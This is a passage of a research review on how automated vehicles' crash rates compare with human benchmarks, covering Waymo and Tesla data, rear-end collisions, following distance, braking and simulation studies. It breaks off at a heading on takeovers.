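Researchers who know a fleet's mileage can compare its crash rate with a human benchmark, but the result can depend on which benchmark they choose. In a 2021 paper on rear-end crashes, Goodall describes an early case in which Google's test cars had 3.2 crashes per million miles that were serious enough for a police report. That was 67% higher than the national rate of 1.92 crashes in police records. Blanco and colleagues (2016) added an estimate of unreported crashes to the national rate, which raised the benchmark to 4.2. The cars' rate was 24% lower than this new benchmark. Their rate was based on only four crashes, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

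### Building the benchmark

In the 50 most populous US urban areas, human drivers have fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The fatal crash rate varies even more between cities. On surface streets, it is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets, so its researchers exclude freeways from the human data and use only the places where its taxis run.

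Within a city, they weight the human rate by where the fleet drives:

benchmark = Σᵢ (fleet's share of miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i).

Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8 per million miles, but the right benchmark for an automated fleet that splits its miles equally between the two areas is 4. The same weighting can account for time of day, but public mileage figures are usually annual averages, so Waymo's main results don't adjust for it.

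The benchmark also should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company reports each crash of its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate the fleet's relative crash rate by more than 70%.

Reporting thresholds are harder to match. Researchers can restrict the comparison to outcomes that both sets of records usually capture, such as injuries and deployed air bags, but this leaves fewer crashes. They can judge from the companies' crash descriptions which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, but this is subjective. Or they can take the human rate from a naturalistic study, where cameras in people's own cars record even slight bumps. Those studies cover a few thousand volunteers in one period, and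 may include very little driving on streets like the fleet's.

Waymo corrects the injury benchmark on its safety data page for unreported human crashes, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. The correction is reasonable, but the 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. It applies no correction to its benchmarks for air bag deployments and serious injuries.

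Finally, the human benchmark usually includes all drivers, sober or drunk, in old cars and new. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, found that Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven cars and 90% below those for recent models, so the age of the cars hardly mattered. There is no comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

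### Test cars hit from behind

Goodall's 2021 study used 256 California crash forms from October 2014 to March 2020 and the automated mileage that companies reported to the state. Its human data came from a US naturalistic driving study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. That study had recruited too many young and old drivers, so Goodall reweighted the data to match the ages of licensed drivers nationally.

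Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles in automated mode (95% interval 14.2 to 20.7). The rate for human-driven cars was 3.6 (3.0 to 4.3), which gives the ratio of 4.8 that Pokorny and Høye quote. Goodall also counted a crash as automated if the test driver had taken over just before it, as happened in 18 of these crashes. Without those 18, the rate is 14.5, still four times the human rate.

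Much of the gap could come from where the companies tested. In the naturalistic study, people in business and industrial areas were hit about twice as often as people overall.

| Hits from behind per million miles | Test cars | People, all roads | People, business or industrial areas | People, urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Car stopped | 8.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
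| Car moving | 8.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The urban column relies on about five crashes in some 0.7 million miles, so its overall interval runs from 2.0 to 16.0. (The separate rates for stopped and moving cars in the last two columns don't add up exactly to the overall ones.)

Only two companies had more than four such crashes. Waymo tested mostly around suburban Mountain View, where its rate was 10.4. Goodall places this within the interval for human drivers in business and industrial areas, but the interval ends at 9.4. The conclusion that the difference isn't significant still holds, because the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 1.4, with an interval from just under 1 to about 2. Cruise tested in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6, or 33.1 without the late takeovers. Both figures are well above the urban interval, but downtown San Francisco is unusually dense, and Goodall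 is right that five urban crashes can't rule out the surroundings as the explanation.

The automated test cars were hit slightly more often while stopped than while moving, whereas human drivers were hit mostly while moving. Since moving test cars were hit at rates similar to those of human drivers in comparable areas, Goodall infers that when and where the test cars stop is a more plausible cause of the difference than how they brake.

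The pooled rates hide a large difference between the companies. Waymo's cars were stopped in 79% of their hits, compared with 30% for Cruise's. Applying these percentages to the overall rates gives Waymo about 2 hits per million miles while moving, which is below the rate for human drivers in business areas. Cruise's rate while moving is about 31, more than four times the urban human rate. So the inference about stopping fits Waymo's cars but not Cruise's.

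Miles are also a poor measure of exposure for a stationary car. A car that spends twice as long at traffic lights for each mile it drives gives other drivers twice as much time to run into it. Hits per stop, or per hour stopped in traffic, would be a better measure, but the companies report neither.

### Driverless cars by crash type

Waymo publishes by far the largest set of driverless results. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo also reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected.

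Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human benchmarks, which were 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates were 0.86 and 0.67. A larger percentage reduction in one city therefore doesn't mean that the system drives much better there.

The next table divides the injury crashes by type. The expected numbers are those that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

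| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

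The list has no entry for head-on crashes, which probably explains why it adds up to 167 Waymo crashes when the overall figures imply about 183.

Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, although Waymo's cars had only about half as many rear-end crashes per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo reduced other types of crash even more. Favarò and colleagues had offered the same explanation for the early test crashes.

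Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it. The count includes injuries to anyone involved in the crash. Air bags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

The main independent analysis separates rear-end crashes in which the automated car was hit from those in which it hit the car ahead, which Waymo's page doesn't do. The analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers started with 977 federally reported incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car in manual mode, which left 736. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police,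 ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's name on its side. Two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 22% of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

The analysis includes per-mile crash rates only for Waymo because it lacked mileage from other companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

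These rates help to interpret Jang's low ratio of striking to struck driverless cars, 0.121. If cars struck others at 9% of the human rate and were struck at 60% of it, the ratio would be about 0.15. For Waymo's cars, at least, the ratio is low because they rarely run into anyone, not because others often hit them.

The 91% is also much more secure than the 40%. If the coders had wrongly excluded two in five of the crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind, the 40% reduction would disappear. Such a mistake is possible because the cars are often stationary in these crashes, and Teoh and colleagues considered only 14% of the incidents with a stopped car reportable. Using a similar standard, Jang's language model classified 26.8% of roughly the same incidents as reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Raising Waymo's counts by the same ratio would leave the cars 60% below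 the human rate overall, but only 26% below it for being hit from behind.

Waymo's later injury figures leave more doubt about whether other drivers injure people less often by running into the back of a Waymo car than by running into the back of an ordinary one. In about half of the 169 rear-end crashes expected of human drivers, another vehicle should have hit the human driver's car. If Waymo's cars never hit anyone and were hit as often as human drivers' cars, the total would fall by about 50%. It fell by 48%. Teoh and colleagues' percentages would produce a fall of about two thirds, but the two analyses use different years, benchmarks and levels of severity, so they needn't agree.

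These results are consistent with the high rate at which Goodall found test cars were struck. Goodall counted every contact, however slight, and studied older software under human supervision. Even now, in 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour, and there is no reliable benchmark for how often human drivers have such slight contacts. Automated cars could easily be in more minor bumps than human drivers but fewer crashes that hurt anyone.

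These results vary in how independent they are of Waymo. Waymo's staff calculated the figures for 271.3 million miles, using a peer-reviewed method and data that anyone can download. Teoh and colleagues did their own coding and built their own benchmark, but relied on crash descriptions written by companies and on mileage from Waymo. Waymo also quotes the institute's research chief among its "safety research partners". The overall reduction is large enough to hold despite these concerns. Even if the coders had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its crash rate would still be 36% below that of human drivers.

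### Night driving

Ren and colleagues' odds ratios suggest that crashes in automated driving are more likely to cause injury at night, and Abdel-Aty and Ding reported problems at dawn and dusk. But neither study measured crash rates, which would require data on the miles driven at each hour.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combines crash records and mileage for 2023 with hourly traffic data from the company Inrix. It compares human crash rates in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of Waymo's driverless cars across 127 million miles driven up to September 2025. All four authors work at Waymo. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study after peer review.

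Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, so these crashes have little effect on the average. The share of Waymo's driving done in those hours is about four times as large. If people drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars, their crash rate would be between 1.41 and 1.71 times the overall average.

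Compared with this adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars had

- 82% fewer crashes with any injury (95% interval 77% to 88%),
- 86% fewer in which an air bag deployed (80% to 93%), and
- 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

Waymo's later results, for 271.3 million miles, also show an 82% reduction, but their benchmark adjusts only for location. Without adjustment for place and time, the earlier reduction in injury crashes would have been 69% to 75%. The adjustment favors Waymo, which is fair if its cars do more of their driving when the roads are dangerous.

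Waymo's rates of crashes with injuries and crashes with air bag deployments were significantly lower than human drivers' in every time period studied. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the difference was significant only between midnight and 4 a.m. and between 8 p.m. and midnight on weekdays, probably because these crashes are rare. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and that 189 of those 359 (53%) would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

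In this fleet, automated driving is no worse than human driving at night, at least for crashes with injuries or air bag deployments. The system may still crash more often at night than by day. The published percentages don't settle that because they compare the system with human drivers. If its crash rate doubled after midnight while the human rate tripled, its advantage would still grow. The results also don't rule out that an automated crash is more likely to injure someone in the dark. They provide little evidence about low sun, since the researchers divided the day by the clock, while dawn and dusk shift with the seasons.

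The human crash rate at 2 a.m. includes crashes by many drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system that is much safer than the average driver at that hour may not be much safer than a sober, rested driver who is ready to take over. The results are a good argument against switching the system off just because it is dark, but they don't show how well an alert person would do instead.

### When drivers choose the mode

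Rates for Level 2 cars raise a different problem, because their drivers decide when to use the system. From July 2018 to March 2021, Tesla's quarterly safety reports, the best-known example, showed between 1.46 and 2.35 times as many miles between crashes with Autopilot as with active safety features alone.

Goodall's 2023 adjustment for road type, which reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, works like the weighting for location. In the naturalistic study that Goodall had used before, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. Autopilot did 93% of its miles on fast roads, which Goodall treated as freeways, and driving without it only 30%. Even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, its crash rate relative to driving without it would be

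(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) = 0.63.

The choice of roads alone would therefore make a useless system appear to prevent 37% of crashes.

To remove this effect, Goodall recalculated both rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, the proportion in the naturalistic study. For the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate rose from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the rate without it rose only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's rate was then 22% lower than the rate without it, compared with 51% lower before the adjustment. In two of the eleven quarters, Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

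The 10% depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which comes from crashes that caused an injury, a violent impact or at least $1,500 in damage. Tesla counts a crash when an air bag or another active restraint deploys. Its rates without Autopilot, between 37 and 63 per 100 million miles, are much closer to the naturalistic study's rate for air-bag crashes (27) than to its rate for the crashes Goodall used (668). In that study, the rate of air-bag crashes was slightly higher on freeways (29) than elsewhere (26). Using the ratio of those two rates instead of 2.01, the adjustment would leave Autopilot's advantage at about 47%.

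But the air-bag rates are based on only about nine crashes, far too few for a reliable ratio. In Waymo's 50-city study, fatal crash rates are 2.3 times as high on surface streets, which also suggests that a ratio near 2 is reasonable. Goodall's 10% is probably closer to the truth than Tesla's 43%, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement. The mileage split is approximate too, since it comes from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, driven largely around Boston.

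Driver age affects how Tesla crash rates compare with those of the general public. Only 0.7% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and drivers of that age crash about twice as often per mile as the average. Adjusting for the national mix of ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment makes Teslas look less safe relative to other cars but doesn't change the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall applied the same age mix to both.

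Adjusting for road type doesn't remove every effect of drivers' choices about when to use automation. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in a lane. Some systems also can't be used in snow or heavy rain. In both cases, the person is left with the harder driving, even on the same road. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before impact. This rule covers some late takeovers, but not a lane change that the driver began well before the crash.

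The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A company that wants to find its system's weaknesses might use automated mode on the hardest streets and have employees drive the cars back to the depot manually. Comparisons of test cars in automated and manual mode need to account for where each mode is used as much as comparisons of Teslas do.

### Manual miles and handovers

Driverless cars avoid this bias, because nobody in the car can switch the system off when the road gets difficult. For the same reason, their crash rates can't measure co-driving. If driver and system take turns, the overall rate is roughly

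crashes per mile = s × (system's rate) + (1 − s) × (driver's rate) + h × (extra crashes per handover),

where s is the share of miles that the system drives and h is the number of handovers per mile. Both rates have to apply to the conditions in which each of them drives. Waymo's results provide the system's rate for one company's cars on certain streets. The benchmark is a rough substitute for the driver's rate, and the handover term is missing altogether. Waymo's remote staff can give a car information when it meets an unusual situation, but this isn't a handover to a driver in the car, and the published rates don't show its effect.

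Measuring the driver's crash rate in a test fleet requires mileage figures for manual mode, which are hard to find. Goodall writes in the 2023 paper that California makes companies report mileage in both modes, but the 2021 paper and the state's current rule describe only automated mileage.

Blanco and colleagues' data on Google's early testing, as Goodall reports them, cover just over 2.3 million miles up to October 2015, of which 1,266,611 were in automated mode, leaving about 1.03 million manual miles. Google's cars had 11 crashes in automated mode and five in manual mode, or 8.7 and 4.8 per million miles. The automated rate was 1.8 times the manual rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 5.2, so the data are compatible with automated mode having a lower crash rate than manual mode or one several times as high. The miles also aren't divided by road, time of day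 or crash type.

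## How people drive behind automated cars

In Goodall's data, early automated test cars were rear-ended several times as often per mile as ordinary cars. Crash counts don't show why. Automated cars may brake unexpectedly or stop where a person wouldn't. People may also follow them more closely or pay less attention behind them. These causes call for different remedies, but they can combine, because a sudden stop is most dangerous when the driver behind is too close or looking away.

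### The events before a crash

In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Song, Chitturi and Noyce turned 168 California crash reports from 2015 to 2019 into sequences of events, such as "stops, moves off, other vehicle hits it". In every case, the automated system was driving until the crash or a disengagement before it. An algorithm then sorted the sequences into seven groups by similarity, as in Yan and colleagues' study.

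Another party hit the automated car in 92% of the crashes. In 40%, the car had stopped before the other party hit it, and in 19% it had slowed down. In most of the 57 crashes in the largest group, the automated car had stopped. This is also the most common pattern in Alam and colleagues' data.

This is only weak evidence that automated cars stop where people wouldn't, because Song and colleagues had no human crashes to compare with. About half of the reports mention a signal-controlled intersection, and people also run into ordinary cars waiting at red lights. In 35% of the crashes the automated car was yielding to another road user, as a person often should too. Andriola and colleagues did compare automated cars with human drivers, and found that stop signs featured far more often in the automated cars' crashes, which is better evidence of unexpected stops.

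The typical sequence in one of the seven groups, "Hesitation", is a car that stops, moves off and stops again. In the listed sequences, only six of the group's 13 cars stopped or slowed again after moving off, so the group is less direct evidence than its name suggests. All 13 crashes happened at intersections in the daytime.

In 16 of the 32 crash sequences in which the automated car slowed down before the other party hit it, a disengagement occurred between the slowing and the collision, so the test driver may have done some of the braking that surprised the driver behind.

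### Following distance

Researchers usually measure following distance as time headway, roughly the time the following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews earlier measurements. In Waymo's recordings of ordinary traffic, Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) found that people followed automated cars at a headway of 2.23 seconds and human-driven cars at 2.38 seconds.

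*Beyond behavioural change*, an analysis of recordings from Lyft's automated cars, found that three factors other than trust contributed to the shorter headways: differences in the phase of following that the recordings captured, in how much the two kinds of lead car varied their driving, and in how they typically drove. The 0.15-second difference therefore doesn't have to mean that people trust automated cars more. They may follow a steady car more closely without treating it as a special kind of car, and doing so may not be any riskier.

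Road tests can separate the effect of labelling a car as automated from the effect of how it drives. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 men in the Netherlands drive repeatedly behind the same Toyota Prius. A professional driver always drove it, but in some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. Half the participants kept a longer headway when the car looked automated and half kept a shorter one, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.722). The satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 metres, or a quarter of a second at the test speed of 60 km/h, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.15 seconds.

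Other researchers sometimes cite this test for the opposite result. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, say it found shorter following headways. Soni and colleagues found those shorter headways at the end of overtaking, when the test car was behind the participant. Participants also said they would pull out in front of the "automated" car with a smaller gap. Both results suggest that people expect an automated car to make room for them, but neither concerns people driving behind one.

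Drivers' beliefs may matter more than the average suggests. In a road test with ten drivers in China, Zhao and colleagues (2020, described in Reddy and colleagues) found that people who believed in automated cars followed more closely when they could recognise the car ahead as automated, while sceptics kept further back. The difference disappeared when the car wasn't recognisable. The sample is very small, but a similar mix of beliefs could also explain why Soni and colleagues' participants split evenly.

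In a simulator experiment by Reddy and colleagues, 47 drivers, some over 70, each drove four scenarios that separately varied whether the other vehicles looked automated or ordinary and whether they drove in an automated or human style. The researchers then estimated each driver's preferred headway and preferred gap when stopped. They report in their abstract that both were smaller behind automated cars. But they found no robust differences between the medians of the four scenarios, so the conclusion depends on the regressions they fitted afterwards. The experiment also can't test reactions to unusual braking, because the driving styles differed only earlier in the route, and the lead cars differed only in appearance where the researchers measured following.

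Surrounding traffic can change headways too. In a simulator study by de Zwart and colleagues (2023), the median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated cars to 1.35 seconds when all the other cars were automated. Participants couldn't recognise the automated cars, but those cars kept short headways, and people may have copied them. In a study by Aramrattana and colleagues (2022), the automated cars kept longer gaps than human drivers, and headways on the main highway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds.

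*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 63 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets drove on a motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the other traffic. As the share of trucks rose, the time drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of all following time. This was because they followed trucks more often, not because they had become more cautious. They always kept further back from trucks than from cars, and the time they spent behind a truck rose from 8% of following time at the lowest share to 48% at the highest. The experiment had no comparison with human-driven trucks, so the trucks' size may matter more than their automation.

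The evidence that drivers leave shorter gaps behind automated cars is mixed, and the difference in real traffic is small. None of these studies measured whether people pay less attention behind an automated car than behind an ordinary one.

### What a gap and a reaction time allow

A worked example shows how much these differences could matter. Two cars travel at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. The second follows 1.42 seconds behind the first, a gap of about 16 metres. That is the average human headway on highways, in seconds, according to *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018). The second car's driver takes 1.13 seconds to start braking, an average that Song and colleagues cite.

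If v is the speed, h the headway, t the reaction time, b the lead car's deceleration and f the follower's, the second car just avoids touching the stopped first car when

vh + v²/(2b) = vt + v²/(2f).

On the left is the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance. On the right is the distance the follower covers before and during braking. Solving for f gives

f = v / [v/b + 2(h − t)].

The table uses three rates of braking for the lead car. A car braking at 1 m/s² stops gently, 3.25 m/s² is a hard stop in ordinary traffic, and 8 m/s² is an emergency stop near the limit of what cars can do. The last two columns give the longest reaction time with which the follower could still avoid a crash by braking at 8 m/s². (In the gentle case, the cars would touch while both were still moving, so those two limits need a separate calculation.)

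| Lead car's braking | Braking needed by an attentive follower | Longest reaction time, 1.42 s headway | Longest reaction time, 1.27 s headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.95 m/s² | 5.3 s | 5.0 s |
| 3.25 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | 2.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.3 s |

An attentive driver at this headway can stop in time even if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and never has to brake harder than that car. This is true whenever the driver's reaction time is shorter than the headway. Hard braking by an automated car therefore shouldn't cause a crash unless the driver behind is following too closely or reacting late.

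Hard braking leaves the following driver much less time to react than gentle braking. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react easily avoids a collision in the gentle stop, but hits the car ahead at about 7 mph in the hard one. Going from gentle to hard braking cuts the time available to react by nearly three seconds. Shortening the headway by 0.15 seconds, the difference in Waymo's recordings, cuts it by only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds.

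The measured change in average headway is probably too small to explain why automated cars are struck from behind at several times the rate of human-driven cars. But averages can hide a few drivers who follow very closely, and those drivers are the most likely to crash.

### Unexpected braking and stopping

The most direct experiment on braking is in *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020). In a simulator, 24 people followed a designed "automated" car through eight intersections with stop signs, and another 24 followed a car that copied the recorded driving of four experienced drivers. The automated car slowed at a constant 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 m/s². Participants behind it braked gradually when it slowed at 1 m/s² and late when it slowed at the three higher rates.

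This seems to support the idea that hard braking surprises people, but the difference in stopping distance could produce the same pattern. A car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking 90 metres before a stop sign if it slows at 1 m/s², but only 28 metres before the sign if it slows at 3.25 m/s². A driver following the car that brakes harder would tend to brake later too, even without being surprised.

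Sharma and colleagues also report that followers' braking differed significantly from the automated car's (p = 0.04) but not from the human-modelled car's (p = 0.85). They didn't test whether one difference was larger than the other, and they found no significant difference within any of the automated car's four braking patterns. The human-modelled cars also braked hard, with decelerations of up to 3.73 m/s².

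Following distance differed more than braking in this experiment. Participants stayed an average of 25 metres behind the automated car and 46 metres behind the human-modelled one. The automated car pulled away from each stop at a constant 0.5 m/s², while participants behind it accelerated at about 1.25 m/s². Its slow starts would reduce the gap even if participants did not decide to follow more closely, much as the Lyft analysis suggests.

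Slow starts have also been measured outside this simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes 120 test runs of Autoware, an open-source driving system. After the car ahead moved off, Autoware took a median of 2.0 seconds to follow, at the slow end of the range that the assessment treats as normal. Its median headway while cruising was 8.51 seconds, compared with a normal maximum of 2.2 seconds. Autoware never hit the car ahead, but a driver behind it who expects it to move off promptly could run into it. This is one of the patterns that Andriola and colleagues found only in automated cars' crashes. Commercial robotaxis use different software and may start more promptly.

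Automated cars may be easier to follow than human-driven cars in ordinary driving. Reddy and colleagues also describe a road test in which nine drivers followed a car that copied either an automated car's speeds or a person's. The drivers couldn't tell which, but Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) found that their speed was 19% less volatile and their acceleration 24% less volatile behind the automated speeds. If automated cars do surprise the people behind them, it is probably more by occasional sharp stops than by their usual driving.

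For *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025), observers rode in driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, for two weeks and logged 367 cases of emergency braking. The main reasons were too little space to other vehicles, conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles rushing toward the taxi's path. A driver behind the taxi may not be able to see these reasons, so even a justified stop could be surprising. The paper gives no mileage and no comparison with human drivers, so the count doesn't show that the taxis braked hard more often than people would.

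Other drivers may cause some of this braking by cutting in. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 lane changes in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the automated cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars, and it was still smaller in front of the automated cars at similar speeds. The automated cars then slowed by 2.4 km/h within two seconds, and the human-driven cars by 1.4 km/h. This could lead to the three-vehicle cut-in crashes that Andriola and colleagues describe.

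One reason for caution is that the cars cutting in were mostly travelling faster than the automated car, so the gap was usually opening, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe the difference as a higher closing speed. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer in front of automated cars (9.1%, compared with 14.4%). Finally, the paper's table gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the lane change, which can't be right if the median distance at one moment of the same manoeuvre was 7.58 metres.

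These studies give somewhat more support to unexpected stops and slow starts by automated cars as a cause of rear-end crashes than to a general habit of following those cars closely. Distraction remains plausible because a rear-end crash almost requires some delay by the driver behind, but distracted drivers also hit ordinary cars.

### Simulated traffic

Traffic simulations let researchers study traffic with a higher share of automated cars than real roads have today. They usually count conflicts instead of crashes. In a typical definition, a rear-end conflict occurs when two vehicles would collide within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed.

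He and colleagues review several simulations of traffic that includes automated cars. Guériau and Dusparic found fewer conflicts on urban, national and motorway networks as the share of connected automated cars rose. Papadoulis and colleagues found the same trend. Arvin and colleagues also found fewer conflicts at simulated intersections, which were safest when 40% of the cars were automated.

These results depend heavily on the rules that the simulated people follow. One common set of rules is the Intelligent Driver Model, which both Reddy and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fitted to their simulator drives:

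acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* their desired gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by speed, and an extra distance that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate. As the actual gap shrinks below the desired gap, the simulated driver brakes harder.

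In its basic form, this model has no reaction delay and the simulated driver never looks away, so the late reactions that mattered most in the worked example can't occur. Such a simulation can show that steadier traffic reduces close approaches, but it is little help in estimating how often a distracted person will run into a robotaxi. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which four car-following models, all fitted to individual drivers, underestimated how hard those drivers braked when an emergency startled them.

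Most simulations also assume that people drive the same way behind automated cars as behind other people. Reddy and colleagues include Guériau and Dusparic's study among these, and found only two that changed the assumption, both by making people more cautious. Hua and colleagues (2020) gave human drivers a gap of 2.4 seconds behind automated cars and 1.8 seconds behind others. Li and colleagues (2023) lengthened the gap behind automated cars by up to 10 metres. Neither study had measurements to support its figure, and the Waymo recordings suggest that people leave shorter gaps behind automated cars. A simulation that used either figure would tend to make rear-end crashes look less likely than they are.

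Chen and colleagues' results suggest a different way to improve simulations, which is to vary following distance between drivers. Differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the study's main measures, including headway and speed, so a simulation in which everyone follows at the average distance leaves out tailgaters.

### Reducing rear-end crashes

The case for smoother braking is the clearest. The worked example shows how much more time it gives a distracted follower, and participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment braked more gradually when the car ahead braked more smoothly. But stopping from 25 mph takes 62 metres at 1 m/s², compared with 19 metres at 3.25 m/s². A car can brake that gently only if it detects early that it needs to stop, and it shouldn't brake gently for a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The realistic aim is to avoid hard stops for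 false alarms and for hazards the system could have detected sooner.

Companies have limited control over where their cars stop. They can choose a quieter place to pick up a passenger, but 73% of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied happened at intersections, where signals and other traffic largely determine where a car has to wait. At a stop sign, an automated car could wait until it can complete the turn instead of edging forward and stopping again. None of these studies tested this approach, and it might annoy the drivers behind.

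A rear signal could warn followers that the car is about to stop, or that it has stopped for a pedestrian they can't see. In the formula above, a warning that makes a driver react half a second sooner has the same effect as an extra half second of headway. None of these experiments tested such a signal. A permanent "self-driving" label, however, might do harm. The believers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment followed a recognisable automated car more closely, and Soni and colleagues' participants accepted smaller gaps in front of one after reading that it drove very safely.

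The case for changing street parking is weaker. Ren and colleagues linked parking to rear-end crashes in automated mode, but their odds ratios are unreliable. Parked cars can hide pedestrians and leave little room to pull out of the traffic lane. Removing some parking near busy crossings might therefore prevent sudden stops, and it would probably help human drivers too, but no experiment covered here varied the parking.

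Researchers have tested lane design only in simulators. Chen and colleagues compared three layouts of a lane reserved for automated vehicles near motorway ramps with a motorway that had no reserved lane, and found no detectable effect on gaps or rear-end conflicts. They could have detected only large effects, because they had 63 drivers, 15 to 17 per layout, instead of the 116 their planning called for. In an earlier Dutch simulator study by Razmi Rad and colleagues (2021), headways were only 0.058 seconds shorter in the lane next to the reserved one than in the lane furthest from it. Reserved motorway lanes also would not help when a robotaxi is waiting at a city stop sign.

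A company with a large fleet could test smoother braking or a rear signal on real streets by assigning it to half its cars at random. Goodall found that other vehicles hit Waymo's test cars from behind about ten times per million miles. At that rate, if each half of the fleet drove 10 million miles, the company would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a one-third reduction in these collisions. It would have to count every contact, including slight ones that federal rules no longer require it to report.

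## Takeovers in experiments and in investigated crashes

People inside an automated car can also react too late. If the system reaches its limits or makes a mistake, someone may have to take over within seconds, and a rushed takeover can end in sudden braking that surprises the driver behind. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, mostly in simulators, and investigators have reconstructed a few real ones that failed.

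### The steps of a takeover

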